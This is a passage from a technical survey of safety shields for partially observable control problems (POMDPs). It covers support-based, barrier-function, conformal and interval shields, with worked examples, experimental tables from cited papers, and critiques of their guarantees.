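Carr and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, on six tasks of this kind. A tracker updates the support at every step, and the learning software hides the blocked actions from the agent. The table shows the average number of violations per task for agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. An episode can have at most one violation.

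| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agents broke the safety requirement in 63% of their training episodes. Giving an agent the support as an extra input, without a shield, helped it learn but did not keep it safe, because the support summarises the past and does not show what an action may lead to.

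The shield also made learning faster in tasks where crashes are common. In the Obstacle task, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, whereas a shielded one reached the exit after about 47, so the shielded learner found the reward early. When Carr and colleagues phased the shield out after 1,000 episodes, the agents kept most of their caution, but their safety was no longer guaranteed.

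The tests also showed that reaching the goal "almost surely" can take a long time. In Evade, where a robot must escape a faster one, a robot moving at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes with a shield, compared with about 1% without it. In Refuel, the shield makes a rover turn back to recharge whenever an unlucky move could strand it. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover can do better by risking running out of fuel.

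### Shields for planning agents

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) uses the same regions with POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by Monte Carlo tree search. POMCP represents the belief by a sample of possible states, called particles. In the paper's example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move east from the corner, it is in the second or third column. A second move east could take it into an obstacle in the fifth column, so the shield blocks that move.

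The experiments tested two ways of applying the shield. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions only from the robot's next decision. On-the-fly backtracking also removes them from the simulated futures. The table gives averages over ten runs. No shielded run entered an unsafe state.

| Task | States | Unsafe states entered without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with prior pruning | Return with on-the-fly backtracking |
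|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

Prior pruning often does badly because the planner bases its estimates on simulations that take unsafe shortcuts, which the shield will block when the robot reaches them. On-the-fly backtracking avoids this mismatch. In the largest task, however, even the planner with backtracking achieved only about half the return of the unshielded planner.

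The particles weaken the guarantee because a sample can miss a possible state. With 10,000 independent particles, the number Sheng and colleagues draw at the start, a state of probability 0.0001 is missing with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. They acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and rely on a large enough sample. On-the-fly backtracking has the same weakness, because it checks only the states that the simulations happen to produce. Tracking the support exactly avoids this problem.

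### Building a shield from smaller ones

For the last three tasks in the table, computing a single region for the whole model took more than an hour. Sheng and colleagues therefore divided each model into parts, such as the rooms of a building. They first compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal. Cells in that region which the robot can enter from a neighbouring room become goals for the neighbouring room, and the process continues outwards. The combined region can be smaller than the true one. In one of their examples, the only safe route from a cell leads into the next room and back, so the room-by-room method wrongly treats the cell as losing.

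*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) computes the shield for each part independently, so the computations can run in parallel. Each part includes the cells just across its border, where its run ends. The agent may take an action only if the shield of every part allows it. For an Obstacle maze with 257 states, computing the smaller shields took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for a single shield. With 401 states, the smaller shields took 1,605 seconds, while the single shield was not ready after 100,000.

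According to the paper, the solvable environments are two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its results show a smaller increase in the number of states. Where the results give both sizes, the largest model solved in parts has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest one solved whole. The claim is easier to defend if size means the number of supports, which grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike.

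Computing the shields independently can also leave the agent stuck, because a part's shield treats a cell across the border as a safe place to stop even if the next part offers no safe action from there. The paper proves only that the agent never enters an avoid state. In the experiments, agents with the smaller shields had no violations and succeeded in 95% of runs after training, as many as with a single shield. During training they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% with a single shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2023, which covered six tasks instead of four, so they probably come from the earlier experiments.

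### When the agent can run out of fuel

With a limited battery, the support alone no longer determines whether the agent can win. Suppose an agent may be two or four moves from a charger, each move uses one unit of charge, and the same route works from both places. For the same support, the agent is safe with four units but may run out with three. Including the battery level in the state would solve this but multiply the number of states by the battery's capacity.

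*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) keeps the battery level separate from the belief support. The paper assumes the agent can read its battery level and tell when it is at a charger. For each support and action, the shield stores the lowest battery level at which the action is safe. An earlier algorithm computes such thresholds efficiently when the agent sees its state, but it gives wrong answers when applied to supports.

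In their counterexample, the agent arrives at one of two places that look alike. One action leads to charging station r and the other to charging station t, but which action leads where depends on the place. The two stations also look alike. The agent eventually reaches the goal from r but never from t. It can't know which action to take, so no policy reaches the goal almost surely. In a graph of supports, however, the goal can follow {r, t}, and the charger provides energy for as many attempts as necessary. The example of the two lifts has the same problem. Adding the true state to each support doesn't fix this, because the algorithm then chooses the right action in each place, as if the agent could tell them apart.

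Ajdarów and colleagues solve this by treating a support as having no charger if it contains any state from which the goal is out of reach. They then recompute the thresholds and repeat both steps until nothing changes. In the example, {r, t} loses its charger, so waiting there drains the battery and no starting level is high enough.

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the shield with POMCP. On a 12 × 12 grid, an underwater vehicle without a shield ran out of energy in 92 of 100 runs, even though the planner treated running out as a permanent breakdown. With the shield, it never ran out and reached the goal in 92 runs. The shield made less difference for an electric car in a model of Manhattan with 22,434 states. Without the shield, the car ran out in only one of 100 runs and reached its destination in 56. With the shield, it never ran out but arrived in only 50. The difference in arrivals could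 be chance, but they attribute it to the shield ruling out the fastest route, which carries a small risk of running out.

### The price of ignoring probabilities

The main criticism of support-based shields is that a state with probability 0.0001 restricts the agent as much as one with probability 0.49. In the door example from the first section, four "clear" readings in a row reduce the belief in "blocked" to 0.00004, but the support never changes, so the shield never lets the agent go through. Scarbro and Mangal accept that such shields are sound but argue that they can be too conservative to use. Carr and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Evade, where the shield blocked moves that would very rarely have led to a collision.

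Scarbro and colleagues also object that existing shields for POMDPs cover only requirements with no deadline, which any small recurring risk eventually violates, as on the slippery grid. Carr and colleagues note that their shields can also be computed for a fixed number of steps, but they still allow no risk within those steps.

In return, nobody has to estimate probabilities. Telling a risk of 0.0001 from one of 0.001 takes thousands of trials, whereas a floor plan is enough to show that a robot can't pass through a wall. The shield also remains valid if the robot starts slipping more often, as long as no new kind of slip becomes possible.

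Knowing which states are possible is most useful when the system rules some things out, as walls, battery limits and lines of sight do. If a camera system can mistake any position for any other, its readings never remove a state from the support. A designer can also treat very rare events as impossible. If the ignored transitions and readings have a total probability of at most ε at each step, the union bound limits the chance that one occurs within N steps to Nε. Until one occurs, the agent stays out of the avoid states. With ε = 0.000001, the added risk over 10,000 steps is at most 1%. The only estimate this method requires is an upper limit on the probability of the ignored events. It doesn't help at the door, where one reading in ten is wrong, because errors that frequent can't be ignored.

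## How can a shield keep the belief in a safe region?

Shields that track only the belief support never let the agent through the door, however many "clear" readings it gets. A shield that tracks the whole belief can tolerate a little risk, since it only has to keep the belief inside a region such as b(U) ≤ 0.1. In 2020, Ahmadi and colleagues built one for formulas of LDTL, the logic with both state and belief predicates. At each step, it checks an inequality on a barrier function, a tool from control engineering for keeping physical systems out of danger. It needs no automaton or precomputed winning region.

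### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to every belief. The number is zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. For the region b(U) ≤ 0.1, one can use h(b) = 0.1 − b(U), the margin that is left before the belief reaches the limit. If b′ is the next belief, the condition is

h(b′) − h(b) ≥ −g(h(b))

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(r) < r for every positive r. It sets how much of its margin the agent may use up in one step. The simplest choice is a fixed fraction γ between 0 and 1, which turns the condition into h(b′) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(b).

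Suppose γ is 0.5 and b(U) starts at 0.02, so the margin is 0.08. After one step the margin must be at least 0.04, so b(U) can be at most 0.06. The limits for the next steps are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.095. The margin can halve at every step but never reaches zero. In general, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) show in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* that the margin after t steps is at least (1 − γ)ᵗ · h(b₀). The condition also makes a belief that starts outside the safe region move back towards it. If b(U) starts at 0.3, it must fall to 0.2 or less, then to 0.15 or less, and so on towards 0.1.

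This check is stricter than requiring the belief to stay inside the region. An action that raises b(U) from 0.02 to 0.08 keeps the belief safe but fails the check at γ = 0.5. A larger γ makes the shield more permissive. The 2019 paper states that the belief stays in a region if and only if a barrier function for it exists, but only the "if" part holds. An action can take a belief from inside the region exactly to its edge, where h is zero, and such an action fails the check for every allowed g. The mistake does not affect safety, because its only effect is that the shield may block some safe actions.

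### Reaching a region by a deadline

For "eventually", the belief starts outside the target region and has to get in. Ahmadi and colleagues use a second function, h̃, which is negative until the belief arrives, and require

h̃(b′) − ρ · h̃(b) ≥ ε(1 − ρ)

with ρ between 0 and 1 and ε above zero. Rearranging gives ε − h̃(b′) ≤ ρ · (ε − h̃(b)), so the gap between h̃ and ε shrinks by at least the factor ρ at every step. The belief has arrived once the gap is down to ε, which bounds the arrival time by

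log((ε − h̃(b₀)) / ε) / log(1/ρ)

Suppose the belief must assign a probability of at least 0.5 to a goal cell, so h̃(b) = b(goal) − 0.5, and b(goal) starts at zero. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, b(goal) reaches 0.5 within 179 steps. With ρ = 0.9, it does so within 18, but the first step must raise b(goal) by 0.06 instead of 0.006.

The condition requires progress at every step, which this h̃ often doesn't register. If a robot knows that it is ten cells from the goal and moves one cell at a time, b(goal) is zero after every possible move, so no action satisfies the condition. A better choice for h̃ is 0.5 minus the expected number of moves on the shortest route to the goal. This value increases with every move in the right direction. It is also a valid test of arrival. Every cell other than the goal is at least one move away, so the expected number of moves is at least 1 − b(goal), and h̃ ≥ 0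 implies b(goal) ≥ 0.5.

### Translating a formula

Ahmadi and colleagues give a rule for each part of an LDTL formula. A belief predicate f holds when f(b) is below zero. h₁ and h₂ are the functions for φ₁ and φ₂.

| Formula | What the shield enforces |
|---|---|
| state predicate A | b(A) − 1 ≥ 0 |
| not A | b(not A) − 1 ≥ 0 |
| belief predicate f | −f(b) + δ ≥ 0, for a small δ |
| not f | f(b) ≥ 0 |
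| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of h₁ and h₂ is at least 0 |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of h₁ and h₂ is at least 0 |
| next φ | the condition for φ at the next belief |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | the condition for φ₁ while h₂ is negative |
| eventually φ | the finite-time condition, up to the arrival bound |
| always φ | the condition for φ at every step |

The first two rows require certainty, so under "always not U" the agent can never go through the door. A designer who accepts some risk has to write a belief predicate instead, such as "always b(U) ≤ 0.1".

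Two rows are weaker than the formulas they represent. The row for f accepts beliefs with f(b) between 0 and δ, where f is false, so δ should have a minus sign. The row for "until" enforces only φ₁, so a full "until" also needs the finite-time condition for φ₂.

### The one-step algorithm

At each step, a planner proposes an action, and the shield computes the belief that the action would lead to. The shield then checks the barrier condition, the finite-time condition or both, depending on the formula. If the action passes, the agent takes it. If not, the shield runs the same check on every available action and, from those that pass, picks the one whose expected immediate reward is closest to that of the proposed action.

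The shield picks the passing action whose reward is closest to that of the proposed action, even if another passing action has a higher reward. If the proposed action has a reward of 5 and the passing actions have rewards of 4 and 9, the shield picks the one with 4. This rule is meant to interfere as little as possible, but two actions with similar rewards, such as turning left and turning right, can lead to very different places. The 2019 paper also has a version without a planner, which takes the passing action with the highest reward.

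Each check requires one belief update, so the computation grows with the number of actions. For a team, the numbers of actions multiply, so three robots with five moves each have 125 joint actions.

### Three robots and a sample

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the shield in a detailed simulation of three robots exploring unknown terrain. A drone looks for a sample, a small tracked robot called the Flipper looks for obstacles, and a Segway that cannot sense its surroundings has to fetch the sample. The robots move on a grid, start from known cells and share all their readings at once. Each can stay still or move in one of four directions, and a move occasionally ends in a cell next to the intended one.

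The formula has the form "always not (f₁ or f₂), and eventually f₃". It requires the belief that the Segway is in the same place as the Flipper, or as any of three obstacles, to stay at or below 0.1. It also requires the belief that the Segway has reached the sample to rise above 0.5 at some point. The finite-time condition uses ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

The planner gave the Segway the same move at every step, so only the shield could steer it. h became negative many times without the shield but stayed positive throughout with it, and h̃ became positive at the end of the shielded run. In the 2019 version, each move had to take the Segway into passable terrain with probability 0.95. A near-optimal plan reached the sample but broke this requirement, and the shield sent the Segway along a longer route beside a building.

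These demonstrations each show a single run and give no success rates or shares of blocked actions. The limits are also looser than they look. The cap of 0.1 applies to each hazard separately, so with four hazards the believed probability of a collision could reach 0.4 at a single step. A Segway that only just meets the goal condition has an almost 50% chance of being in the wrong place.

### Readings that have not arrived

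The next belief depends on the next reading, which the shield does not have when it checks an action. The algorithm uses the latest reading instead for every candidate action, so its guarantee applies only if the next reading is the same.

Suppose a robot is about to enter a cell that contains a pit with probability 0.04. A sensor that is right 90% of the time reports "pit" or "clear" when the robot arrives. The robot is certainly safe now, so h is 0.1, and with γ = 0.5 the next h must be at least 0.05.

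| Reading used in the check | Next b(U) | Next h | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clear", as in the previous cell | 0.005 | 0.095 | yes |
| none (average over both readings) | 0.04 | 0.06 | yes |
| "pit", which has probability 0.13 | 0.273 | −0.173 | no |

The algorithm allows the move, and the belief then leaves the safe region with probability 0.13. If the latest reading had been "pit", the algorithm would have blocked the same move, even though that reading is about a different cell.

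One remedy is to require the condition for every reading that could follow. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* does this offline by searching for a function that separates the initial beliefs from the unsafe ones and never increases, whatever the action or reading. Such a function proves every policy safe, whereas a shield would need the condition only for the action it allows. But in the example, requiring the condition for every reading rejects a move with a risk of only 0.04.

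The same difficulty arises for robots in continuous space. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) describes a belief that changes smoothly between measurements and jumps at each one. It treats the next measurement as a random variable, so the probability of a jump out of the safe region can be calculated. In the paper's example, a drone must stay on the near side of a wall at 2 metres with probability 0.9. For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the barrier function is h = 2 − μ − 1.28σ. Suppose σ is 0.5 metres, the drone hovers at the edge of the safe region with μ = 1.36, and its position sensor also has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The next measurement reduces σ to 0.35, which raises h, but it also shifts μ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.35. The belief therefore leaves the safe region with probability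 0.30, even though the drone has not moved.

A safety margin can absorb small jumps in the belief. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) control a robot among an unknown number of moving objects and set the barrier to a stricter risk level than the one they need. If the required level is 0.05 and the barrier is set at 0.01, a measurement can raise the expected number of objects in the danger zone by 0.041 before the belief violates the requirement. An object that suddenly comes into view can raise it by far more. The controller also does not ensure that the belief returns to the stricter level before the next measurement, which Han and colleagues leave to future work.

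Using the whole belief led to fewer failures in their simulations. A robot had to keep four moving objects in view, and a run failed if the robot lost sight of any of them. The controller that used the whole belief failed in none of 100 runs with the barrier at 0.01 and in five with it at 0.2. Controllers that reduced the belief to a single estimate per object failed in 49 and 31 runs.

Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, average over the next measurement instead. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, they put a lower limit on the expected next value of h. An unlucky measurement can still make h negative, but they bound the probability. For example, if h is at most 1, starts at 0.9 and keeps at least 99% of its value on average at each step, it becomes negative within K steps with probability at most 1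 − 0.9 · 0.99ᴷ. This bound is 0.19 for ten steps and 0.67 for a hundred. For the true state, they add the probability that the estimation error ever exceeds a chosen margin.

For their 2026 safety filter, Vahs and colleagues assume that no measurement pushes a safe belief out of the safe region. Under this assumption, if each interval between measurements has a risk of at most δ, the robot stays safe through M intervals with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. They saw no such jump in their experiments, but a measurement can easily push a belief near the edge out of the region, as happens with the hovering drone. To limit the total risk to 0.05 over 50 measurements, δ has to be 0.001. The paper's formula for δ omits a "1 −" and gives 0.058, which guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.05.

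### When no action passes

The 2020 algorithm picks the best of the actions that pass, but doesn't specify what to do when no action passes. This can happen after a bad reading, or because the shield looks only one step ahead. The designer derives h from the formula, and the method doesn't check that every belief in the region has an action that keeps it there. The car heading for a cliff could therefore meet the condition until it was too late to brake. The two parts of the three-robot formula can also conflict if the only way to make progress towards the sample is to pass close to an obstacle.

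Later controllers differ in how they handle the case where no control input meets all the constraints. The guarantee for the 2026 filter from Vahs and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Han and colleagues let their controller violate the barrier condition, at a high penalty, when no input satisfies it. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but the guarantee lapses when the situation is most dangerous.

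In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) compute the barrier function by looking ahead over the whole horizon. They treat the effect of measurements on the robot's estimate as a disturbance that is limited in size but always as harmful as possible. An estimate belongs to the safe region only if some way of steering keeps the robot safe in this worst case. A safe choice therefore exists by construction from anywhere inside the region, and the worst case already accounts for future measurements.

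The method sets a limit on the estimation error using test runs in which the true state is known. With 99 runs, one records the largest error in each and sets the limit to the 95th smallest of these values. In a new run under the same conditions, the error stays within this limit at every sampling time with probability at least 0.95. The controller then treats every obstacle as larger by this limit, plus an allowance for growth in the error between samples. The main drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

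### Multiplying separate beliefs

The three-robot formula measures the risk of a collision by multiplying the belief about the Segway's position by the belief about the position of the Flipper or an obstacle. The product is the probability that both are in a given cell only if the two positions are independent, given everything the robots have observed. If each is in the cell with probability 0.3, the product is 0.09, which is within the cap of 0.1, but without independence the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3.

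Independence is doubtful here. The robots update their map of the terrain using their beliefs about their own positions, so an error in a robot's estimated position carries over to the map. The products also must be summed over all cells. If two independent robots are each equally likely to be in any of the same four cells, the product for each cell is 0.0625, but the probability that they share a cell is 0.25.

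The joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of positions, avoids both problems. The probability of a collision is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations in which two robots have the same position. This sum is an ordinary b(U) and requires no assumption of independence. But two robots on a grid of 100 cells have 10,000 combinations of positions, and three have a million.

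To handle several hazards at once, *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) uses a separate barrier function for each constraint and adds the risks instead of multiplying probabilities across hazards. The sum is a union bound, so it holds whether or not the hazards are independent, but the probability for each hazard still has to be correct.

Han and colleagues also assume that objects are independent, but their guarantee hardly depends on it. For a risk level of 0.05, their condition limits the expected number of objects in the danger zone to 0.0513. The probability that at least one object is there is then at most 0.05 if the objects are independent, and at most 0.0513 if they are not, since this probability cannot exceed the expected number.

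## What if the sensor or transition probabilities are uncertain?

A shield that uses a belief relies on the model used to compute it. Suppose the model assumes that the door sensor is right 90% of the time. After one "clear" reading, the agent believes that the door is clear with probability 0.973. If the sensor is really right only 80% of the time, the agent still computes 0.973, but only 94.1% of the doors it tries are clear, so it crashes at 5.9% of them instead of 2.7%. A shield with β = 0.95 allows all these attempts because it checks only the computed belief, and it cannot detect the error from that calculation.

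Sensor error rates are especially hard to know when a neural network interprets images from a camera, because designers have to estimate the rates from a limited number of labelled images. They can allow for this uncertainty by having the network return several possible states for each image, or by computing a range of beliefs instead of one.

### Several possible states for each image

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues takes the first approach. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single best guess into a set of guesses. In the standard version, the designer takes labelled images that the network did not train on and records the probability the network gives the true state in each. The designer then picks a cut-off that at least 95% of these probabilities reach. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cut-off,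 so it may hold several states if the image is blurred and only one if it is clear.

If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95. This probability is called the coverage. The bound holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets.

The shield uses a state-based shield to look up which actions are safe in each state in the set, and allows only the actions that are safe in all of them. The table applies this to the earlier section's taxiing aircraft when it faces straight ahead, under the absolute rule with λ = 0.12.

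| Positions in the set | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| left | straight, right |
| centre, left | straight, right |
| centre, left, right | straight |
| left, far left | right |
| far left, far right | none |

The aircraft has no safe action in the last row, but it would have one if it knew which of the two positions it was in.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on 5,500 simulated camera images, with 15% reserved for calibration. They used a model checker to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally made failures less likely than a state-based shield that treats the network's best guess as the true state. With a coverage of 0.95, the aircraft seldom got stuck and was more likely to finish. With 0.99 or 0.995, the sets were larger and the aircraft got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish. Failures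 fell at these levels partly because a stuck aircraft can no longer fail.

### How the shield undermines its own calibration

The coverage guarantee requires new images to resemble the calibration images, but a shield changes which states the agent visits and how often. To see how much this can matter for the door, suppose the calibration data contain one look at each of many doors, and the network reports the correct belief after that look. For 95% coverage, conformal prediction gives the set {clear} after a "clear" reading and {clear, blocked} after a "blocked" one. The set misses the true state only when a blocked door reads "clear", so the coverage is 98%.

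The shield therefore lets the agent go whenever it reads "clear". An agent can keep looking until it gets such a reading, which takes ten looks on average at a blocked door. Blocked doors then account for 69% of all readings instead of 20%, and coverage falls to 93%. The crash rate rises much more, from 2% to 20% of all doors, because the sets that miss the true state are the ones that let the agent go. A shield that tracked the belief would stop this agent, since each "blocked" reading lowers b(clear).

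Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They want to prove that each allowed action stays within the risk limit λ with a probability at least equal to the coverage. The proof would be easy if the calibration data came from the shielded agent, but the first data can come only from an unshielded agent that acts at random. They suggest using the first shield to collect new data, recalibrating, and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

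Each round of recalibration changes the agent's behaviour again. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, also notes that a change to the filter requires either fresh calibration data or some other bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) derives such a bound by taking the previous round's threshold and adding a margin that depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one.

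Any such correction requires measuring how far the new data differ from the old. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this is hard to do in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the inputs into regions and computes an enlarged error bound for each, which is valid if the shift within that region is small enough.

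### Intervals for the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem by estimating Z(o | s), the probability of each output o in each state s, instead of the network's overall accuracy. These estimates remain valid when the policy changes, because an aircraft that spends more time at the far left doesn't change the network's error rate there. They don't hold in fog or with a dirty lens unless the new error rates happen to stay within the margins of the old estimates.

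In practice the separation is less clean, because each state in the model covers a range of real positions. If the network makes more errors near the outer edge of the "far left" range, a policy that drives along that edge raises the error rate for the whole state.

The margins come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes a confidence interval for a probability from the number of times an event occurred. Suppose a designer tests the door sensor 100 times at clear doors and 100 times at blocked ones, and it is right 90 times in each case. The 95% interval for the probability of a "clear" reading is 0.824 to 0.951 at a clear door and 0.049 to 0.176 at a blocked one. By the union bound, both intervals contain the true probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

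After one "clear" reading, b(clear) can now be anywhere from 0.949 to 0.987. A shield with β = 0.95 must use the lowest value, so it blocks the agent until a second "clear" reading. With 1,000 tests at each kind of door and the same error rate, the lowest value would be 0.967, and one reading would again be enough.

Larger models need many intervals. The taxiing model in this paper, TaxiNet, has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it has 256 error rates. For an overall confidence level of 0.95, each interval can have an error probability of only about 0.0002. At that level, a misreading that never occurred in 100 images has an upper limit of 8.8%, compared with 3.6% for a single 95% interval. The paper's experiments use intervals with α = 0.05. If this is the error probability of each interval and not of the whole model, the union bound gives no overall guarantee for TaxiNet.

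### A set of beliefs

A POMDP with intervals instead of exact observation probabilities is an interval POMDP. Each sensor model that fits the intervals can lead to a different belief, and the shield keeps a set that contains all of these beliefs.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, in which the state never changes. At the start, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two outputs. In state 1, the first has a probability between 0.65 and 0.95, and the second between 0.10 and 0.30. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the first output's range narrows to between 0.7 and 0.9. In state 2, the same reasoning narrows the first output's range to between 0.2 and 0.4.

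Suppose the network now gives the first output. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief was lowest, state 1 produces this output as rarely as possible and state 2 produces it as often as possible:

lowest b′(1) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value:

highest b′(1) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31, or about 0.871

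If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case probability of being safe is 7/13, or about 0.538. The shield blocks it at β = 0.6 but would allow it at β = 0.5. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a belief of 0.727 in state 1 and allow the action at β = 0.6.

With more states, the worst case is harder to find. Bayes' rule multiplies uncertain beliefs by uncertain error rates and then divides by an uncertain total. The exact set of beliefs can have an irregular shape, and the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The interval shield replaces this set with a simpler one, defined only by the lowest and highest probability of each state. It finds these limits by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

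The products and the division in Bayes' rule aren't linear, so the method rewrites both. It replaces each product with four linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. In the two-state example, if the belief is 0.5 and the output probability is 0.8, the inequalities allow any product from 0.39 to 0.41 instead of exactly 0.40. The method handles the division by rescaling all the unknowns so that the total becomes a fixed number, which does not affect the result.

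For each action, another linear program finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the simplified set, that the state-based shield would allow that action. The interval shield allows the action if this probability is at least β. The simplified set contains every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the approximation can only make the shield stricter.

The set also allows the error rates to change from step to step within their intervals. Suppose the agent at the door gets one reading of each kind, and the intervals are those from 100 tests. Then b(clear) is at least 0.56 if the error rates are unknown but fixed, but it can be as low as 0.49 if they can change between readings. Scarbro and Mangal choose the more cautious version partly because the shield then doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at every step.

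### What the interval shield guarantees

Let C be a set of safe states and H the number of steps. Let γ be a lower bound on the probability that the agent is still in C after one step, if it starts in C and takes an action that the state-based shield allows there. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with a confidence level of 1−α,

Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

The bound requires that the run starts in C and that the agent always takes an action the interval shield allows. At each step, the state-based shield would also allow that action in the true state with probability at least β. When it would, the agent stays in C with probability at least γ. The bound has the same form as the earlier one for agents that see their state, 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ, but applies to the probability of a safe run instead of an unsafe one.

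In all four test models, γ is 1. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The real systems did better than the guarantee. On TaxiNet, 66% of runs avoided failure at β = 0.95. On the Obstacle task, 94% did, compared with a guarantee of 0.28 for its 25 steps.

The proof multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the run has been safe so far. But the shield's belief is based only on the actions and observations, not on whether the run has been safe. This doesn't affect the proof if failure is permanent and the state-based shield allows no action after it. Failed runs then only lower the probability that an action is allowed, so excluding them can only raise it. TaxiNet has such a failure state.

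If a run can leave C and come back, the product is no longer a valid bound. In the worst case, the 5% error at each step falls entirely on runs that had been safe until then, so no safe runs are left after 20 steps. Only the union bound, 1 − H(1 − βγ), remains valid, and it is zero for β = 0.95 and 20 steps. One remedy is to discard the part of the belief outside C before each update, as Zhitnikov and Indelman do with unsafe states.

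### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four tasks. TaxiNet takes its error rates from a real taxiing network. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Obstacle and Refuel are modified versions of the grid tasks that Carr and colleagues used. Obstacle has 49 cells but only three different observations, and in Refuel the agent cannot directly observe whether it has any fuel left.

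The same neural network proposed the actions each time, and when a shield blocked one, the agent took a random allowed action instead. Each run ended in a failure, a stuck agent or a safe finish. The true error rates were picked at random from within the intervals. For shields with a threshold, Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β, and the table shows the one with the fewest failures. Each entry gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck.

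| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5, 21.5 | 5.5, 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sample of 500 beliefs from the set | 26.5, 26.5 | 8.5, 86 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5, 15.5 | 16, 52.5 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 84 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5, 91.5 | 1, 99 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9, 91 | 1, 99 | 1.5, 0 | too many supports |

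On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, compared with 35.5% and 15.5% for the single-belief shield. On Obstacle, it reduced failures from 16% to about 6% but raised the share of stuck runs from about 52% to 80%. On CartPole, the choice of shield made little difference because a single reading almost identifies the state.

The support-based shield found no winning support on TaxiNet. An aircraft that could see its position could always stay safe in this model, so the problem is the camera, which can confuse positions that require different actions. An empty winning region should block every action from the start, yet 9% of these runs failed, and the paper does not explain why.

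Part of the interval shield's advantage on TaxiNet comes from the choice of β. Its best result was at β = 0.90, but at β = 0.95 it failed in 34% of runs, about as often as the single-belief shield at that threshold. A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

A second test is stronger evidence. Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for error rates that would make the interval shield fail as often as possible. With these rates and β = 0.95, the interval shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. They tested each candidate on only five runs, so they may have missed worse error rates. In a further test with intervals of different widths, the lowest failure rates at β = 0.90 were much closer, at 27% and 29.5%. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

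A designer who wants as many runs as possible to finish would choose differently. With β = 0.90, 63% of TaxiNet runs finished safely under the single-belief shield, compared with at most 53% under the interval shield. On Refuel, 97% of runs finished under the shield that uses only the latest reading at β = 0.5, 3% failed, and none got stuck.

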